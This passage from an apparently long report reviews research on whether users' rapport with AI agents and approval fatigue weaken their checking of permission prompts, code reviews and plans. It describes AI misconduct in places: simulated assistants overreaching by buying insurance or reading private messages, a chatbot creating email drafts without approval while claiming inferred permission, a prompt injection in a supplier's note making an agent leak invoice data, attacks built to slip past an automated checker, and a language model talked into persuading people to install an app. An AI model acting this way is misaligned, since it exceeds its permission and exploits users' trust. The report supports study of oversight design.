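The agents' mistakes affected the women differently. P6 was hurt when her agent forgot things about her, even though she recognized this as an engineering problem. She told it how she felt, then discussed changes to its design with it. P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tools, and she eventually lost patience and spent more time with a different model. P2 tried to repair her agent after its personality seemed to change, but in the end put it aside for a while.

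*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested whether a chatbot could win sympathy after making mistakes. The 244 participants labeled 20 images with the chatbot's help. It suggested the right label for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologized, blamed its dusty, badly cooled workplace and long hours, and promised to do better. It gave these explanations in a factual tone to some participants, and expressed sadness and helplessness to others. The researchers also varied whether it had a human name and whether it used emojis.

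Participants felt much more sympathy for the emotional version, rating feelings such as compassion and tenderness at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 3.26 for the factual one. They also comforted it more in their messages and said they were more willing to help it (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.76), though the difference in willingness was only modestly significant (p = .037). A human name and emojis also led people to offer more comfort. One participant, whose chatbot used emojis but kept to a factual tone, wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." But neither the name nor the emojis significantly affected people's willingness to help overall.

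In Scott-Sharoni's experiment, by contrast, people punished a humanlike agent for not cooperating. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' chatbot apologized and blamed its circumstances, while the agent in the game chose not to cooperate. An agent that apologizes sadly after buying the wrong ticket might therefore keep more of its user's goodwill than one that just reports the error.

Goodwill doesn't necessarily make people less careful. The example of help that Li and colleagues gave participants was correcting a wrong label, which is a form of checking. But participants only said they were willing to do this, and there were no more images to label after the apology. Someone who feels sorry for an agent might look over its next purchase to help it get things right, or approve the purchase quickly to avoid making the agent feel worse. To find out which is more common, the researchers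 would have needed to give participants more images, some of them wrongly labeled.

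## Repeated permission prompts and code reviews: scrutiny that fades without friendship

People can also stop checking an agent without feeling anything for it. Approval prompts look much alike and the agent is nearly always right, so reading the next one starts to seem pointless. If repetition alone can make people careless, then finding that long-time users approve bad actions wouldn't show that closeness contributed. The evidence comes mainly from coding agents, which ask for permission much more often than an agent like Ana's.

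### One dangerous command

The most direct test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

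Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent, which looks like attention wearing out, accounts for few of the approvals. Most testers approved the command even when they saw it early. If everyone had done as well as those early testers, about 179 people would have blocked it instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it.

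Testers may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their own work. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they grant permissions more readily in a controlled environment. Some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test could do any damage. Others may not have understood the command, because what is clearly dangerous to Anthropic's engineers isn't necessarily clear to everyone who writes code. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so testers may be less careful in their own work than they were in the test.

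The comparison of early and late testers has weaknesses too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. Testers who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of that group. If it contained 100 people, five of them blocked the command, and given sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, which is still well below 17 percent.

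Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, so a poor human score suited its argument. In March, the company had written in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the check was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but in a post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks. An independent repeat of the experiment with testers would be just as useful, preferably with people working on their own projects.

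### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of these users are clicking by reflex. But most of the actions a coding agent requests are harmless, and approving a harmless request is usually right.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for bad actions. One user reads every prompt, blocks nine of the ten bad actions, and refuses 21 harmless commands because there is a better way to do the job. Another refuses 30 prompts at random and usually stops none of the bad actions. Both approve 97 percent, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish an excellent supervisor from a useless one. The real users with this approval rate reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which at least shows that they don't approve everything, although a plan gives them more to disagree with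 than a permission prompt does.

The 97 percent figure also excludes actions that users' settings let through without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as running any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off altogether.

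The remaining prompts probably concern more unusual actions, and the wariest users probably see the most of them. Both should make refusals more common, so a 97 percent approval rate is somewhat more worrying than it would be if everyone saw every prompt.

Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March. People may have become more careless by August, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or the company may have counted different users, so the rise isn't good evidence of habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a prompt they have seen many times.

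An agent's good track record can be a reason not to read a prompt, but it is a much weaker reason to approve a dangerous command after reading it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is bad, and this command's wording is 500 times as common among bad commands as among good ones. Then there is about a one in three chance that it is bad, which should make almost anyone stop. So the testers who approved the command probably hadn't read it, hadn't understood it or didn't think it mattered in a test. Only not reading it is a lapse of attention, and Anthropic's figures don't show how common that was.

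### Prompts that people read and misunderstand

Users can look careless in a record of approvals when the problem is the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and files and finds that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

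A browser game gives a rough idea of how well people spot threats when they know to look for them. Players approve or deny an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed about 12 percent of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 35 percent of commands that opened files outside the agent's task, such as saved passwords for cloud services.

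Players did worst with a command to run the project's "analyze" script, which sent data to an outside server. They approved it 65 percent of the time. The game showed the script's contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt, so players could have found the problem, but they seem not to have looked there. Ana might make the same mistake if her agent explained earlier in the chat that the only cheap ticket was for Sunday and then asked her to approve "train ticket, $148".

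Players also blocked many safe commands, including 45 percent of requests to delete the output of an earlier build, a routine task for developers. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so without also blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands, while players of the game missed about a third. The players had volunteered, knew there were threats, and saw one in about every three commands. The testers had no warning and saw only one in a whole session. The commands also differed, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause, but other research suggests that how rare the threats are matters a great deal.

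### Warnings, rare targets and reliable machines

The worry about approval fatigue is older than AI agents. It grew out of experience with browser warnings and cookie notices, which repeatedly ask people for the same kind of decision. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a field study of 25.4 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70.2 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, according to *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), an article from the marketing firm Digital Applied.

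Some of those clicks, like some of the Claude Code approvals, were probably right, because a harmless site can have a badly configured certificate. Clicks on cookie notices are even harder to interpret. Accepting often takes one click and refusing takes several, so a person who accepts may be tired of the notices, not mind being tracked, or want the quicker button.

Habituation can be fast. Digital Applied, citing a 2020 research review, says attention starts to decline after two or three exposures. If that holds for permission prompts, most of the decline could happen in the first minutes of using an agent, and Anthropic's "early" testers might already have passed that point. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another, though, had become more cautious after reading horror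 stories about agents.

People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 percent of the targets when one was present half the time and 30 percent when one was present 1 percent of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show much the same pattern as novices, so professional experience doesn't seem to protect against it.

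Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that a searcher has to decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target and how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, people can still recognize them, but they mainly demand more evidence before saying that one is there. As a result, they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

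A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands may similarly need to see something very alarming before refusing the next. Anthropic's experiment can't confirm this because the company didn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands. If those refusals also became rarer as sessions went on, the testers had become more willing to approve everything; otherwise, they had become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

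Feedback makes the comparison with agents less certain. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, such as spotting road hazards, in which people became less inclined to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Repeatedly learning that there was nothing to find apparently leads people to expect nothing. An agent's users get similar feedback whenever they approve an action and the work continues without trouble. But work can also continue smoothly after a bad approval, so users may come to think that bad actions are even rarer than they are.

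People also monitor reliable machines less closely than they should, which researchers call complacency. In the classic experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

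After about 20 minutes, people whose system had stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. Consistency may be enough to make people stop watching, even if the system isn't especially reliable. When people only had to watch for malfunctions, though, they caught nearly all of them, regardless of the system's reliability.

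Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached a similar conclusion in a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Approval prompts nearly always compete with other work, since people use an agent to free their attention for it. Ana is thinking about her father and the release when her three prompts arrive.

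People became less careful with the flight simulator, browser warnings and baggage scanners without having to like them, so rapport isn't needed to explain careless approval.

### Growing approval of agents' code

Agents also propose changes to shared software projects, where another person usually reviews each change before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections or just comment. Reviewing a change takes longer than answering a permission prompt and leaves a public record.

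*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The table orders the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, and compares the first tenth with the last tenth.

| Reviews of agents' code, from Yu and colleagues | Least experience | Most experience |
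|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 points, and comments on the code fell by 22 percent. The rise in approvals is 6.7 points when Yu and colleagues compare the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Both figures describe roughly the same trend, but the first is larger because it compares the two extremes. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so.

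Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned that the agents were good, the reviewers would have approved more changes but inspected each one as closely as before. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Someone who learns that an agent rarely makes mistakes has good reason to inspect its work less, so a drop in inspection is as consistent with learning as with habituation. Comments also don't measure inspection directly. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would get fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Better code would also get more approvals, which would produce the link between more approvals and fewer comments.

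The time people took to review changes is equally hard to interpret. The median wait between a change being ready and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer because the queue was growing, but the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of changes written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8 percent of these changes and 30.7 percent of the agents' changes. By June, they approved 29.1 percent of the human changes, about ten points below the rate for the agents' changes, so the rise in approvals of agents' code wasn't simply part of a general increase in leniency.

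That result is also evidence against general tiredness as the explanation. A reviewer worn out by a long queue should approve colleagues' code with little checking too, unless agents' changes are so alike that people tire of them in particular. Reviewers seem to have changed how they treated agents' work, either because they trusted it more or because it had improved. Human-written changes may also have become harder to approve if agents had taken over the easy jobs. The figures for human-written changes come from a broader group of reviewers and don't follow each person over time.

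To find out whether the agents had improved, Yu and colleagues tested whether approvals rose with the date or with the reviewer's experience. Experience seemed to matter more, since approvals rose with it for 65 percent of the reviewers they could analyze and with the date for only 46 percent. But reviewers gain experience as the year goes on, and half of them had written 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. An agent's work can also improve with a team's experience rather than with the date, because the team learns to give it better instructions.

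The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code got better. Counting the bugs that approved changes later caused could provide one. If the changes reviewers approved once they were experienced caused more bugs than those they approved early on, they had probably become too careless; otherwise, they had saved themselves some work without letting more bugs through.

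The data so far fit a mixture of reviewers learning and reviewers becoming less careful, and learning may well be the larger part. Rapport is unlikely to explain most of the decline in scrutiny, because an agent's change arrives as code with a description attached, and the reviewer may never have chatted with the agent. However, nobody asked these reviewers how they felt about the agent.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

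People who approve fewer individual actions may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 percent for beginners.

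Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach would be sensible for code on their own computer, where most mistakes can be undone. It works less well for an email, which has already been sent by the time the user thinks of stopping it.

The increase in interruptions may also overstate how much people supervise. Users who see every prompt can object by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them, 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 percent from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Another 32 percent supplied corrections or missing technical information,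 which could include catching a mistake.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing than most, from the beginning, to let an agent run. People who found Claude Code unreliable and gave up would appear only among the beginners.

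Checking less can be right when an agent needs less intervention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of times people intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A researcher who saw only the drop in interventions could have mistaken it for complacency.

### Closeness grows over the same months

Users get used to approving prompts over the same months that they build rapport with an agent and see its track record grow. After three months with her agent, Ana would have answered a few hundred prompts, nearly all of them harmless. If she then approved a bad purchase, her friendly conversations with the agent might have had nothing to do with it.

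Comparing only people who have seen the same number of prompts wouldn't solve this. Someone who enjoys an agent's company may give it more to do, and so see more prompts and get used to them faster. Rapport would then make the person less careful through repetition, and holding the number of prompts constant would hide that part of its effect. But if people give an agent more work because it is competent, and come to like it for the same reason, ignoring the number of prompts would make rapport seem to cause carelessness when it doesn't.

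Interruptions are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's records show that people interrupt agents more as they gain experience, but the records can't show the reason. Users who are at ease with an agent may be quicker to ask why it is doing something, which would be a benefit of rapport. Experienced users may also have learned which actions tend to go wrong.

Rapport can also do much more damage when users are still paying attention, because they have more care to lose. Suppose rapport halved the share of bad actions a user blocks. For people like Anthropic's testers, who block about 14 percent, the number of bad actions getting through would rise from about 86 in 100 to 93. For a careful user who blocks 90 percent, it would rise from 10 in 100 to 55.

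Findings about coding agents may therefore be a poor guide to personal ones. A developer approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon is already checking so little that friendly conversation could hardly reduce it further. Ana answers only three prompts in an evening, so she still reads them, but buying a train ticket isn't alarming enough to put her on her guard. She may well check the date if the prompt arrives on its own, but might not after the agent has spent twenty minutes sympathizing with her about her father.

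## What approval screens can do: comparing ways of asking the user

If people approve bad actions because they like an agent or are tired of its prompts, a company could change how the agent asks for approval without changing its personality. The agent could show users more about an action, ask less often, or let them decide some things in advance. Researchers have compared several of these designs, but they didn't vary how friendly the agent was, so we can only infer whether a design would still work for someone who feels close to an agent.

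### Rules written in advance

Users could set rules before the agent starts work, so that less depends on their mood when a prompt arrives. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea in a preregistered experiment with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read bank transactions and private messages.

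One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight go ahead and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or require the assistant to ask first. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran automatically.

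| Result in Yan's experiment | Approving every action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review is less certain because it was no longer significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. People completed 94 percent of the needed actions when asked to approve each one, 97 percent with automated review, and a similarly high share with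 rules. Rules saved little time because writing them took about half a minute.

The rules protected people so poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they usually said yes, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went through. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping anything they needed, which they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule.

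It is unclear why they approved so much. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts of that kind, so those who did see them may already have been more lenient. But that can't explain why the group blocked a smaller share of overreach overall, since that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people felt that writing "ask" was cautious enough and relaxed afterward. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so a company that only surveyed its users would not have noticed the problem.

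Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and some may have wanted the insurance. People who had earlier said an assistant should never do something still approved 24 of 56 such actions when it asked, which is a better sign of carelessness. But they may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group to enlarge it, but the gap was slightly larger among the randomly assigned participants alone.

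A "never" rule should work well even when the user has grown fond of the agent, because it blocks the action without asking the user. An "ask" rule doesn't protect against rapport in this way. If Ana had told her agent to ask before spending money, she would have seen the same ticket prompt after the same twenty minutes of sympathy. Yan's participants approved a lot of overreach by an assistant they had known for a few minutes, so users can be very lenient even without rapport.

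### Commands, plans and consequences

Approval screens differ in what the user approves. Ana could approve a command that edits one file, a plan for fixing the bug, or a consequence, such as a change to the system her customers are using.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but they could also reject more plans because each plan has more steps to object to. If users objected to each step 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would reject about 39 percent of plans with 16 steps.

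Users may also reject a plan over taste, such as a preference for a different software library. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous plan. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant some bad plans, as it planted a dangerous command in its study of 1,053 testers.

Plans could still make overreach easier to notice. If Ana's agent had proposed a weekend with her father, with the ticket and the email to her manager as steps, she might have noticed that she hadn't decided to go. The separate prompts cover only the ticket and the email, not the decision to take the trip. But the agent writes the plan, and someone who feels understood by the agent may find it thoughtful and accept all of it. Rapport therefore seems likely to weaken users' checking of plans more than their checking of a bare list of actions, though nobody has compared the two.

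Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and refusing one action may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach. A user could then forbid anything that requires their password, not just opening the file that contains it.

### Showing what an action would do

Users may learn little about a command's effect by reading it. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a dense script that checked for the file, changed it and searched the result. The user could also choose never to be asked again about the editing command, and so could easily give Codex permission to change other files too.

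Sometimes even a clear description of the action isn't enough, because what makes it harmful happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the report contains the invoice details the user said not to send.

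To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them bad. Twenty people used each of four screens. The first had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but it stated the consequence in a sentence (for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows) and linked that sentence to the relevant steps.

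| Screen tested by Hossain and colleagues | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of bad requests fell by 31 points between the first screen and the last, while approvals of good ones fell by only 6, so the better screens seem to have helped people tell good requests from bad, not just refuse more often. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 points better than the log, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations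 that depended on a chain of several steps.

If 20 of every 1,000 actions were bad and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the consequence screen for every action would stop about six more bad actions per 1,000. It would also lead people to refuse about 57 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The extra refusals and time could be worthwhile for payments and messages to other people, but hardly for calendar entries. People who rarely see a bad request might also stop reading the consequence screen.

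The consequence screen should help counter the effects of rapport because its facts come from a separate program that records what the agent did, not from the agent. A charming agent therefore couldn't make a purchase sound more sensible than it was. The screen also repeats the user's instructions word for word. If Ana saw "I wish I could be with him" above a request to spend $148, she might realize that she hadn't asked for a ticket. But the screen can only compare an action with limits she has stated, and she never told the agent to keep the hospital out of her email.

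### Whose voice makes the request

An agent can ask for approval in the conversation. Ana's agent might write that it has found a seat on Saturday so that she can be with her father, and offer to book it. Or the system around the agent could show a plain notice with the date, seller, price and refund terms, and a button to refuse. The button would let Ana refuse without having to say no to an agent that has just been kind to her.

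The nearest precedent comes from voice assistants. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a panel of eight specialists in areas such as privacy, security and regulation strongly agreed that when an assistant asks for permission to share personal data with an outside app, the request should be clearly distinct from the app's own speech, for example by using a different voice. Earlier research on Amazon's Alexa had pointed out that users couldn't tell a trustworthy consent request from an outside app's own speech. The panel gave opinions, and the study didn't test anyone's behavior or examine whether users might like the app too much to refuse.

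Research on how apps and websites word their requests gives mixed results. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared websites' explanations for their permission requests with records of what Chrome users did. Explanations with a positive tone were associated with an 18 percent increase in the rate at which people granted permission. But sites that write good explanations may also ask at better moments or give people more reason to trust them.

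Experiments have been less favorable to friendly wording. In *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), 960 people responded to permission requests from imaginary phone apps. The politer wording "we would like" reduced the odds of approval by 29 percent compared with an impersonal statement that the app needed permission. Someone with a 50 percent chance of approving the impersonal request would have about a 42 percent chance of approving the polite one. *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) randomized whether 2,579 Android users saw a reason for the request and what that reason was. It found no effect on their decisions, which depended on the type of app and on demographics.

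So friendly wording doesn't reliably win approval from people who have no relationship with the app. People may respond differently to a request from an agent that has comforted them for twenty minutes, but these studies can't show how differently.

A separate notice would probably help most when users feel awkward about refusing, and it might also interrupt the quick rhythm of a chat. It would help less if the user had come to believe that the agent rarely makes mistakes, since they would apply that belief to the notice too. It wouldn't help at all if the user preferred not to look, like the woman who left her companion's letters unread.

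An official-looking notice could backfire if people deferred to it, as Scott-Sharoni's participants did to a robotic voice. It might also lead users to think the company had already checked the purchase. If nobody has checked it, the notice should make that clear.

### Fewer prompts and standing permissions

Asking less often leaves users more attention for each remaining request, but they don't necessarily block more overreach. In Yan's experiment, participants with automated review spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those who approved every action. They still didn't block more overreach, even though it made up most of the actions they saw. A session with 18 prompts may be too short for approval fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts could help more over a working day.

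A company can also reduce prompts by offering standing permissions, which let one decision cover hundreds of later actions. The user's trust at that moment may therefore matter more than at any single prompt. Yan's participants rarely granted standing permissions to an assistant they had just met. By contrast, 62 percent of Claude Code's users have either turned off its permission prompts at some point or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The two groups differ in many ways, including their technical knowledge and how tired they were of prompts, so this doesn't show that familiarity made people more willing to grant permissions, though it does show that caution at the start may not last.

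Some tools suggest permissions based on what the user has approved before. Yan proposes that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could suggest a rule for that person, which the user would confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may have been tired or in a hurry. Asking the user to confirm the rule partly addresses this, though a tired user may approve the rule as carelessly as the messages. If rapport with the agent contributed to the original approvals, the rule would carry that influence over to later messages.

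Standing permissions would be safer if they expired or were easy to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, had no control for withdrawing access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it if the user returned to them. A permission that a user granted while feeling friendly toward the agent could therefore remain after that feeling had changed.

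Narrow permissions are probably the best protection here. An agent that can spend up to $50 at one railway company can't do much damage, no matter how much its user likes it. But the user still sets the limit, and someone who trusts the agent may set it at $500.

### Actions that can be undone

Users have less need to judge an action beforehand if they can reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent can see what each command did and undo its mistakes, and the user reviews the remaining changes before making them permanent. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and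 needed less user involvement.

This design could reduce the effect of rapport because the user doesn't have to review changes in the middle of a conversation. Ana could look at the code on Friday morning, when she might be more alert and feel less grateful. But she would still have to look, and a long list of changes at the end of a task can be as tempting to approve unread as a prompt.

Many of the actions that matter most for personal agents can't be held back in this way. The file system needs the user's approval before it lets an agent read a secret, because the read can't be undone. An email could be held in an outbox for ten minutes, but it can't be held back once it reaches the manager. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. That saves a click, but it treats doing nothing as agreement, so it would be a poor choice for actions a distracted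 user might regret.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. This would help users decide which actions to check most carefully. But a prompt could mislead them if it described a purchase as "refundable" when the refund was a voucher that expires in a month.

### Letting software do the routine checking

The strongest case for automated review is that people are bad at routine approvals. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. But people choose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

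The checker also missed 12 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the checker, the share it missed fell to 7 percent. The attacks were harder to catch than what an agent would normally do, so these figures don't estimate the checker's everyday error rate. In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Its published evidence is about Claude Code, and checking whether a command deletes a database may be easier than checking whether an email is tactless.

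Automated review should be the most resistant to rapport, because a program can assess an action without taking part in the conversation. Yan's reviewer received the user's task and a neutral description of each action, but not the assistant's chat. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does not use the agent's account of its own work. When they used it to block suspicious actions without asking anyone, harmful actions in 120 attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

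To rely on such a reviewer, people also need to know when it is in use. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking, saying it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this off without blocking the tool entirely. A draft does little harm, but users can't judge how much checking to do themselves if they don't know which actions they will be asked to approve.

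In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that software can't entirely replace people. Users' instructions are often vague, and a reviewer can't know their unstated preferences. An attacker who can trick the agent may also be able to trick a similar model that checks it. They also note that, as of April, all 21 products they examined kept people involved in security decisions. This last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made automated review the default, but the first applies even to a perfect reviewer.

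Software could sensibly approve routine actions and block clear violations, leaving people the decisions that depend on what they want. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software could also refer cases to the user when it lacks evidence, and show the user what is missing.

People would then answer fewer questions, but harder ones. A reviewer could confirm that Ana's ticket comes from a real railway company and that the new code passes its tests. It would still have to ask her whether she wants to travel on Saturday and whether her manager should know about her father. She has just been discussing these subjects with the agent, so these are the decisions that the agent's sympathy is most likely to affect.

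## How to measure the effect of rapport on approvals

An experiment could show whether an agent's sympathy leads its user to approve more bad actions. No published study appears to have had people hold either a friendly or a neutral conversation with an agent and then approve or refuse its purchases, emails or code. Two experiments came fairly close, and what they left out shows what a direct test would need.

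### A week of messages, then a request

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines whether criminals could automate romance scams. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers, and the human persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human.

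Installing an app on your own phone is a real action, and here it followed a week of friendly conversation. But both partners had instructions to build rapport, so there was no comparison with a partner who didn't try to. The partners also recommended different apps, and volunteers had sent most of their messages to the model. People might respond differently to an agent they know is software.

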